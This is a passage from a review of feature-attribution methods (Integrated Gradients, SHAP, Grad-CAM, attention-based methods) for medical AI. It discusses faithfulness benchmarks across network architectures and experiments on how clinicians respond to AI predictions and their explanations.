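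The premise about interactions is also correct, but it has little to do with depth. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) for ten yes-or-no findings, which is 1 if the patient has all ten and 0 otherwise. For a patient with all ten and a baseline with none, IG and Shapley values both give each finding 0.1, although removing any one of them would lower the output from 1 to 0. With only two findings and an output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), each would get 0.5. The gap between a finding's attribution and the effect of removing it therefore grows with the number of interacting findings, even in a network with a single ReLU.

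The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on what complete and linear attributions can reveal about changes to the input also applies to shallow networks. Five ReLUs in one hidden layer are enough to build the one-feature counterexample with the triangular bump, so a hospital cannot avoid these limits by using a network with three layers instead of 100.

A network's width can matter more than its depth in determining how hard it is to compute exact SHAP values. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarised networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. They showed that the calculation takes polynomial time if the number of units per layer is limited, even if the network is deep, but remains hard if only the number of layers is limited. Clinical networks are rarely binarised and often have hundreds of units per layer, so this result doesn't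 make their exact SHAP values easier to compute.

### One score for different networks

Most deletion tests compare attribution methods on one network. Comparing networks is harder, because one network's output may fall further than another's simply because it is more confident or less used to images with holes. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test that avoids both problems, the in-domain single-deletion score:

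1. Train the network a little further on photographs, half of which have one randomly chosen patch blanked out, so that missing patches become familiar.
2. Divide each test photograph into 16 patches, blank them one at a time, and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
3. Add up the attributions within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all the test photographs.

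Only the order of the patches counts, so rescaling a network's output doesn't affect the result. The software places blank patches at random, so their positions can't reveal the class as they can in ROAR. The extra training barely affected accuracy, lowering it by less than one percentage point in a few networks and raising it in most others.

The table shows how the scores of most attribution methods changed when the researchers changed the network.

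| Network | Accuracy | Scores compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (18 layers) | 70.6% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | Lower |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | 78.5% | Lower |
| VGG-16, an older convolutional network | 72.1% | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 82.7% | Lower |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation | 75.1% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation or bias terms | 73.3% | Higher still |

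Scores also fell with depth among VGG networks. Across all designs, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores. For a similar gain in accuracy, adding layers reduced scores more than widening the layers did.

No general-purpose method did well even on ResNet-50. IG with a baseline of random noise scored highest, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. IG with a baseline of zeros scored 0.196, and adding SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.049, although SmoothGrad had done best in the deletion test on ECGs.

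These results are the best evidence for the argument from complexity, but they have two possible explanations. Attributions may describe deeper networks less faithfully, or deleting one patch at a time may be a worse way to test attributions for those networks. Suppose a network adds 2 to the logit for pneumonia if it finds cloudiness in at least one of two patches of lung, and 0.5 for a third patch. If both of the first two patches are cloudy, deleting either one changes nothing because the other is enough, while deleting the third lowers the logit by 0.5. The exact Shapley values are 1, 1 and 0.5, so they rank the patches in the opposite order, and their correlation with the effects of deletion is −1. If deeper networks have more redundancy of this kind, even exact Shapley values would score lower on them.

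A ranking of networks can depend on how researchers fill the deleted areas. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) compared networks that detect defects in semiconductor wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. When they filled the deleted areas with zeros, a vision transformer had more faithful maps than two convolutional networks and a transformer with a layered, image-like structure. When they used blurring instead, the order reversed. Hesse and colleagues got nearly the same ranking with other fills (correlations of 0.96 and 0.99), but they were ranking attribution methods on one network rather than ranking networks.

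The ranking of attribution methods may also change with the architecture. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. One reason they give is that some transformers process an image in separate windows. Gradients pass less freely between these windows, so the window grid can show up in the attribution map.

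### Sharp bends, bias terms and normalisation

The ten copies of the toothed network are an extreme case of what Balduzzi and colleagues named "shattered gradients" in 2017. They studied networks at the start of training and found that the gradients at neighbouring inputs become nearly unrelated as layers are added. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow this down considerably. ResNets and DenseNets, both common in X-ray research, have them. Shattering should therefore be weaker in these networks than their depth suggests, and it may not explain why scores fell between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152.

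Some of the speckle in gradient maps comes from the sharp corner in ReLU. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) kept the rest of the architecture fixed and rounded this corner by different amounts. Sharper corners produced finer speckle on every set of images they tried. They conclude that the speckle reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels.

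If so, a speckled map may be faithful to the network. Smoothing the map afterwards, as SmoothGrad does, produces something closer to an explanation of a smoother network that isn't in use. Training with a rounded ReLU avoids this mismatch because the network making the prediction is itself smoother. The experiments used everyday images and varied the sharpness of the ReLU's corner, not the network's depth.

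Bias terms are constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. In a ReLU network without them, doubling every input doubles the output. The gradient is then constant along the line from a baseline of zeros to the input, so IG can be computed from one gradient instead of 200, and saturation cannot occur. Normalisation layers rescale and shift the signals between layers, and the shift acts as another bias term. This may be why removing normalisation alone raised the scores of every method that Hesse and colleagues tested, although they also consider that normalisation itself may be harmful.

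Removing both lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and would also limit what a network could learn from laboratory values. If zero represents the average patient, and a patient is average in everything except lactate, a network without bias terms can only change the logit in proportion to the excess lactate. It cannot learn that the danger begins well above the average level, or that it flattens out at higher levels.

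### Chest X-rays and deeper networks

Among published comparisons, no medical study has repeated the test by Hesse and colleagues exactly, but two have varied network depth on chest X-rays. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Cedro and Chlebus (2024) trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers to detect COVID-19. The smallest was the most accurate, at 98.4%, and the largest reached 95.9%. Eleven of twelve statistical tests found no difference in how well the networks' attributions matched outlines of the disease. The test set had only about 437 images, so the gap in accuracy is about 11 patients, and each network was trained only once.

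*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), the larger follow-up, covers five explanation methods, including IG and GradientSHAP, and 11 networks, each trained three times. The three image sets are COVID-19 X-rays, pneumothorax X-rays and photographs of pets. This time ResNet-101 did at least as well as ResNet-18 on the COVID-19 images, so its earlier deficit probably came from the training procedure or chance.

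Of 90 tests of whether network size had an effect, 48 found no significant difference. The largest network in a family did best in 11, and smaller networks matched or beat it in the other 31. Most differences were negligible or small.

The main score is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, counting only as many pixels as the outline contains. A random map would score about the fraction of the image that the outline covers, shown in the last row.

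| Network | Parameters (millions) | AUC, pneumothorax | IG pixels inside the outline, pneumothorax | IG pixels inside the outline, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.86 | 3.2% | 21.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.87 | 3.0% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.86 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.86 | 2.3% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.83 | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 21.4% |
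| Random map, roughly | – | – | 1.4% | 18.1% |

IG's maps scored only slightly better than random even for the smallest networks, so the scores had little room to fall as layers were added. The lack of a clear trend is therefore weak evidence that depth is harmless. The scores also measure only how plausible the maps are.

Cedro and Chlebus also used the pet photographs to test whether the maps depended on the networks' weights. Randomising ten layers changed the IG maps more in ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18, even though ten layers are a much smaller share of ResNet-101. They interpreted this as a stronger dependence on what the network had learned, but the same result would be expected if the deeper network's maps were simply more fragile.

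The accuracy figures are more direct evidence on whether accuracy requires complexity. On pneumothorax, a network with 7 million parameters had an AUC of 0.86, and one with 303 million had 0.80. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the large transformer, which may need more data than 12,047 X-rays or a different training schedule. But a hospital with a dataset of this size would have gained no accuracy from the larger network. The near-perfect results on COVID-19 are less informative, because shortcuts can make that task easy for a network of any size.

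### Hospital records and attention

Transformers and some other networks contain attention layers, which combine the entries in a patient's record using weights that sum to 1. The network computes new weights for each patient. Developers often present these weights as a built-in explanation because a heavily weighted entry appears important.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention makes attributions more faithful. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task they trained StageNet, a recurrent network; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a Transformer. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen cases per task and scored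 each attribution method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

| Method | Beat random attributions | Beat IG |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method (attention only) | 6 of 6 pairings | 4 of 6 |
| IG, 50 steps | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

IG is the most dependable of the methods here that work on all three networks. However, the nine pairings share one database and three designs, and the count of wins doesn't show how large the wins were.

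Chefer's method starts from the attention weights, which show where information flows but not whether it raises the output. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products, and combines them across the layers. An entry gets a high value if the network attends to it and that attention supports the prediction. The values don't sum to the prediction, and they can't show that a reassuring result lowered the risk, so they can't replace the signed bars in a SHAP chart.

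Fan and colleagues call the method the most faithful of the six. Its lead over IG is thin. It won four of six comparisons, and if the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about a third of the time by chance. It clearly failed only on the Transformer for length of stay, which had an accuracy of 24%, compared with 58% to 59% for the other two networks. They attribute the failure to poor training, but this explanation is weak because a faithful method should describe a poorly trained network as well as a well-trained one.

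Chefer's method has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a fifteenth of the time that IG did. KernelSHAP would need an estimated 300 hours to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data, and LIME 64 hours, so Fan and colleagues recommend against both. That advice is reasonable for auditing a whole hospital's predictions, but 300 hours comes to about eight seconds per case, which is fast enough for a doctor who wants to explain one prediction.

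DeepLIFT did worse than random attributions in three of the nine pairings, all involving networks with attention. This could be chance, since six of the nine pairings involved attention and three picked at random would all involve it about a quarter of the time. But attention may plausibly explain the poor results, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the patient, whereas DeepLIFT has simple rules for weighted sums and for steps with one input.

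Attention can also compensate when part of the input disappears. Suppose two abnormal results each have an attention score of 4 and a value of 1, and an uninformative entry has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The layer weights each entry in proportion to e raised to its score, so each abnormal result gets a weight of about 0.495 and the output is 0.991. Removing one abnormal result raises the other's weight to 0.982, so the output hardly changes. The gradient with respect to either score is only about 0.005, so a method that relies on it would rate both results as unimportant. Shapley values give each about 0.495, because they also include each result's effect when the other is absent.

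To account for this compensation, GIM changes how gradients pass through attention. It did worse than random attributions in two pairings and did best only on a network without attention. Compensation may therefore matter less in these fairly small clinical networks than in the large language models GIM was developed for.

The experiment doesn't show that attention improves explanations in general. DeepLIFT performed worse with attention, and Chefer's method cannot run without it. Fan and colleagues say that the extra attention layer did not harm performance, but the AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis.

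### Networks built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand directly, instead of adding explanations to models they can't. She reasoned that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be just as complex. She also disputes that accuracy requires complexity, especially for tables of meaningful measurements such as laboratory values.

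Additive models are the simplest example. They give each measurement its own curve and add up the results, so the curves describe the model completely, and IG and SHAP provide little extra information. However, a given lactate level must add the same amount to the score whatever the blood pressure is. Developers can include a term for a pair of measurements that interact, but 30 measurements have 435 pairs, too many for a doctor to study.

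BagNet-33 applies a similar idea to images by scoring windows of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averaging the scores. Its own attributions scored 0.797 in the test by Hesse and colleagues, compared with 0.255 for the best general method on ResNet-50. The test suits BagNet-33 unusually well, because deleting one patch removes little more than that patch's share of the average. BagNet-33's accuracy was 68.4%, 8.5 points below ResNet-50's.

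In an X-ray 224 pixels wide, a window of 33 pixels covers about 15% of the width. BagNet could detect the texture of a cloudy lung, but no single window shows enough of the image to compare the width of the heart with that of the chest. BagNet might still recognise an enlarged heart by adding up evidence from fragments of its outline. A network designed this way will probably suit some diagnoses much better than others.

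B-cos networks use the whole image. For any one image, the network acts as a single weighted sum of the pixels, so the contributions add up to the logit without a path or a background set. A B-cos version of ResNet-50 reached 75.8% accuracy, only about one point below the standard version, but its score of 0.314 was not much above IG's. The weights depend on the image, so blanking one patch changes the contributions of all the others. As with IG, an exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the contributions match the effects of deletion.

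These accuracies are for sorting everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, and the loss of accuracy in medicine could be smaller or larger. The X-ray results suggest that a simpler network could work for some tasks, but ResNet-18 is simpler only in size and is no easier to interpret.

*SAP-ViT* (2026) is a vision transformer for medical images that produces an attribution for each patch as part of its prediction. On brain scans and COVID-19 X-rays, it beat SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM on a faithfulness score that combines deleting patches with adding them back. It also did best on breast ultrasound, but not on pneumonia X-rays, possibly because the signs of pneumonia are spread over more of the image. Hesse and colleagues warn that scores from step-by-step deletion depend on how confident a network is. Part of SAP-ViT's lead could therefore come from a difference in confidence if the other methods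 were applied to a different network.

### Large medical models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own probability. If the model reads a 2,000-token note and writes a 100-token answer, explaining every answer token in terms of every note token produces 200,000 attributions. Someone has to either choose which part of the answer to explain or explain the probability of the whole answer.

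In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested IG and ten other methods on six models that answer questions about X-rays, including two versions of MedGemma. To find cases in which they knew what the model relied on, they kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an editing program removed the finding from the area experts had marked, and gave the same answer when the program edited the rest of the image. This left 3,940 cases. In about half of them, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

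This is much better evidence about faithfulness than overlap with experts' markings alone, because the edits show that the marked area affected the model's answer. The evidence is still imperfect because the model may have used only part of that area, in which case a faithful map would look too small.

For direct answers, IG's overlap with the marked areas (intersection over union) was only 9% to 13% across three collections of X-rays. Xiong and colleagues turned each map into a box using one fixed threshold, which could put speckled maps at a disadvantage. When they chose the threshold separately for each method and model, IG's overlap rose to 26%, about the same as for the attention weights and occlusion.

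Even 26% is a poor result. Chefer's method, which had done very well on hospital records, found nearly 100% of the marked area by drawing boxes around almost the whole X-ray. Those boxes overlapped the marked area by 39%, 8% and 23% on the three collections, so the tuned IG boxes were little better than no localisation at all. Sadanandan and Behzadan's negative correlation between IG and occlusion effects on MedGemma also suggests that IG performs poorly.

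MedFocus, the method Xiong and colleagues propose, tests the model more directly. It divides the X-ray into 11 named parts, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blanks each part or a sensible combination of them, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. Its average overlap was 38%. The doctor gets the name of a body part instead of a speckled map, but the method can't identify anything smaller than these parts, so for a nodule in the left lung it can identify only the lung.

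Only 2.3% of questions passed the filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and 4.9% passed for a version trained further on medical data. On the rest, the model either answered wrongly or did not depend on the marked area in the required way, so a map highlighting the lesion would often be misleading, whichever method produced it.

When models from the same family wrote out their reasoning, the part of the X-ray that MedFocus found to matter most tended to overlap more with the experts' markings for larger models. The argument from complexity predicts the opposite, though this result comes from MedFocus, which blanks whole organs, and not from IG or SHAP.

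For text, Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment found only weak agreement between attributions and measured effects, but it used GPT-2 Small and film reviews. A large model that reads clinical notes differs in size, training and subject, so neither that result nor the better ones on laboratory values necessarily apply to it.

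## Experiments with clinicians

An attribution benefits a patient only if it changes what somebody does. The usual hope is that doctors who can see the reasons for a prediction will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues write in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that explanations should in theory help intensive care physicians to "reject unsafe AI recommendations".

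### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

Experiments on this claim measure different outcomes, which need not move together:

- Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually ask about it in a questionnaire.
- Acceptance, or reliance, is behaviour. It is how far doctors' decisions move towards the network's advice.
- Accuracy is how often the doctors' decisions are right.
- Accuracy when the network is wrong shows whether doctors can reject bad advice.

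An explanation can make doctors more accurate by persuading them to accept more predictions, even if it doesn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a network chooses between two diagnoses for 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. If doctors accept 80% of its predictions, whether right or wrong, they diagnose 74 patients correctly, 72 by accepting right predictions and 2 by rejecting wrong ones. If an explanation persuades them to accept 90% of right and wrong predictions alike, they diagnose 82 patients correctly, but they also accept 9 of the 10 wrong predictions instead of 8.

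### Integrated Gradients maps for eye doctors

The most direct test of Integrated Gradients (IG) with doctors is *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), in which ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease in 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients. They worked either with no help, with the network's predicted grades, or with both those grades and an IG map.

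| Moderate or worse disease | Unaided | Grades only | Grades and IG map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the grades. The map added 1.2 points of sensitivity, which is small compared with the 95% confidence interval of 84.9% to 92.5%. Grades and maps together improved accuracy for patients with the disease but reduced it for patients without it (p = 0.006). If the small differences in the table are real, and 100 of 1,000 people at a screening clinic have moderate or worse disease, adding the map to the grades would find about one more case and cause about five more false alarms.

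One possible reason is that IG produces a map for every photograph, including those of healthy eyes. A doctor who expects the map to mark lesions could mistake its speckle for a lesion. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The maps may still help with difficult photographs. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the same project, with nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. For patients with the disease, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and the maps. The network alone scored 57.5%. The maps helped when the network was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when the patient had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. For most other photographs, they gave no benefit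 beyond that of the network's grades.

The doctors with maps did better than the network, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. But these averages combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether the maps helped with the corrections. Both kinds of assistance also made the doctors more confident and slower. The extra time shrank with practice, more sharply for the maps.

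### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

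Each participant first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased model. The study randomly assigned 226 of the participants to also see image explanations of the predictions.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
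| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Even at the top of that range, explanations would have reversed less than two thirds of the drop in accuracy that the model caused.

An explanation can fail to protect a doctor from a model's error because it shows no sign of the error, as when a false positive has a plausible map, or because the doctor doesn't act on the sign. Jabbour's experiment points to the second reason. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

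A more faithful attribution method would not have solved this problem. The participants may have failed to recognise what the map highlighted, since ribs and lungs overlap on an X-ray. Or they may have recognised it and assumed that the model was right to use it, for reasons they didn't know. The accuracy figures don't show which of these happened. A written label such as "bone density" might help with the first problem but not the second.

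Half of the predictions in the experiment came from biased models, so the results don't show how much harm a hospital should expect. Based on the point estimates, predictions without explanations would do more harm than good if a model behaved like the biased models for more than about 20% of patients. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%, but the estimates are too uncertain to be confident that the two thresholds differ.

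### SHAP charts and acceptance

Jabbour's participants saw explanations of images. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each fictional patient, the doctors made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. Each doctor saw all three forms, with six patients per form, in an order that varied between doctors.

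The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor followed it completely. If a doctor first orders 2 units of blood, sees advice to order 4 and settles on 3, the advice has a weight of 0.5.

Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation. Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with the result only, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the clinical explanation. Among residents, who are still in specialist training, it was 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Trust, satisfaction and usability scores correlated with acceptance but did not always rise with it. In surgical departments, trust scores rose from 25 to 29 to 31, but the increase in acceptance from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

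Higher acceptance is a benefit only if it brings the decision closer to the right one. Suppose a patient needs 3 units of blood, a doctor first orders 2 and the system advises 4. With a weight of 0.34 on the advice, the final order would be 2.68 units, or 0.32 too low. With a weight of 0.73, it would be 3.46 units, or 0.46 too high. The explanation that increased acceptance would have made the order less accurate, even though the advice and the doctor's first order were equally far from the correct amount. Researchers who measure only acceptance therefore cannot tell whether an explanation improved the decision.

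The clinical explanation also added text to a chart, and text alone may be persuasive. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared how members of the public and medical students responded to SHAP and to Occlusion-1, another explanation method. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart, so participants probably preferred the text. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who study explanations written by language models, say the effect of format on medical decisions is unclear.

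Many studies measure only clinicians' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining SHAP with a language model's text "increases trust", and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper states that this survey is not clinical validation. By contrast, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations to a prediction did not significantly change professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model reached its recommendation.

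### How much explanations add to the prediction

The same gap between opinions and performance appears in a systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Attribution methods were the most common kind of explanation, used in 37 studies (72.5%). Clinicians generally rated them well in questionnaires, but the most rigorous studies found much less benefit.

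One of these studies tested SmoothGrad maps with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse. If all the others changed for the better, the net gain of 0.8 points would mean that the maps changed only about 2% of decisions.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a similar pattern with another kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. The model explained its estimate by showing parts of training images that resembled the new one, with heat maps.

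| Stage | Average error in days | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 23.5 | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73% |

The explanations' effect on the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The stages came in a fixed order, so practice may also account for some of the improvement. Confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but trust, if anything, fell, perhaps because the explanations did not match how the participants judged age.

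Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, or relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own and not when it is worse. This measure is closer to the claim under test than trust or acceptance is. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% without explanations to 69.2% with them, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.3).

Participants varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more (correlation 0.74), and neither experience nor age predicted who would benefit. But the model's average error was only 9.4 days, so anyone who copied its predictions more often would probably have improved, whether or not they understood the explanations.

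Specialists and non-specialists may also respond differently to explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which only doctors outside the specialty benefited from explanations. They also cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

### Heat maps, similar images and written reasons

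*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment, which compared three kinds of explanation with the prediction alone among 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

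Each participant saw 12 photographs of skin and, at random, one of four forms of advice: the prediction with its confidence, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. Grad-CAM is neither SHAP nor IG, so the heat-map results are only indirect evidence about those methods.

The lay people judged from photographs whether a mark on the skin was melanoma or a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with AI. The network was right on 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw.

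| Form of advice | Change in accuracy when the network was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

As in the fictional example with 100 patients, the explanations that helped most when the network was right did the most damage when it was wrong. The extra loss from written reasons, compared with the prediction alone, was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four forms were not. Heat maps hardly differed from the prediction alone, whether the network was right or wrong.

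Written reasons did best overall only because the network was right so often. If the network's accuracy fell below about 58%, written reasons would lead to lower accuracy than the prediction alone, assuming their effects stayed the same. A hospital or app developer who tests explanations with a good model could choose the form that does the most harm when the model is used on unfamiliar patients.

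The language model wrote its reasons to fit the label that another network had predicted, so they could sound plausible without reflecting how that network made its prediction. In one case, the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the reason given in support was that one half of the mole did not match the other.

The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction only and 17.7 with written reasons, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

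Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. The figures support this conclusion less than they seem to, because physicians who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician first mistakes Lyme disease for eczema and then adopts the network's wrong suggestion of another rash, the physician has followed bad advice, but measured accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. The lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

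A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is fairer. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", which the researchers defined as being right only on photographs that the network also got right. This measure has a related weakness, because a physician who ignored the network could easily count as deferential. Two of the network's 12 predictions were wrong, and a physician with an accuracy of 11.5% would miss both of those cases about 78% of the time. Deferential participants would therefore be expected to have lower unaided accuracy, and they did. The researchers interpret this result as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

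Written reasons had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. This may matter even if accuracy does not improve, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

Among physicians who received written reasons, seeing the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, although final accuracy was about the same in either order.

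### What clinicians say about conflicting explanations

Attribution methods often disagree about the same patient, which might undermine doctors' trust. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They showed them alerts for two patients from a system that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with the top three factors according to two explanation methods.

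For the first patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Most participants did not mind the conflict as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

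This tolerance is sensible if the explanation only prompts a bedside examination. It would be riskier if a doctor chose a treatment based on the highest bar. The interviews also can't show whether conflicting explanations help staff spot a false alert, because both alerts were correct.

Twelve of the 14 participants said that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations by plausibility in this way could lead staff to prefer the less faithful of two. Participants also wanted to see trends in vital signs instead of routine facts such as length of stay. Yet length of stay was among the most important features in the benchmark by Brankovic and colleagues, which involved the same kind of alert. Hiding it would make a chart more useful at the bedside but would conceal a feature the model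 may rely on.

Heart specialists made a similar distinction between uses in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. The paper compared SHAP charts with a method called Anchors and with counterfactual explanations, which show how the prediction would change if the patient's values were different. Most interviewees liked SHAP for a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine it with at least one other type of explanation. One described SHAP as most helpful for "the current snapshot" and counterfactuals as support for what-if reasoning.

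That division of labour fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on what-if questions. But if a change lowers the predicted risk in a counterfactual, a doctor could still mistake that change for a treatment.

### The dispute over a "false hope"

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single decision, because a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and has to rely on unjustified intuition. They recommend "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models as a more direct means" of achieving what people want from explanations. Ghassemi, who later worked on the dermatology experiment, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based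 on user expertise* that both AI and explanation methods can make people defer to a machine.

Cinà and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but deny that these justify abandoning explanations. They point out that researchers often misuse p-values, and that the remedy is better training rather than an end to significance testing. They also argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between validation and explanation. Because trials take time, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date, Cinà and colleagues want clinicians to be able to notice faults that validation missed.

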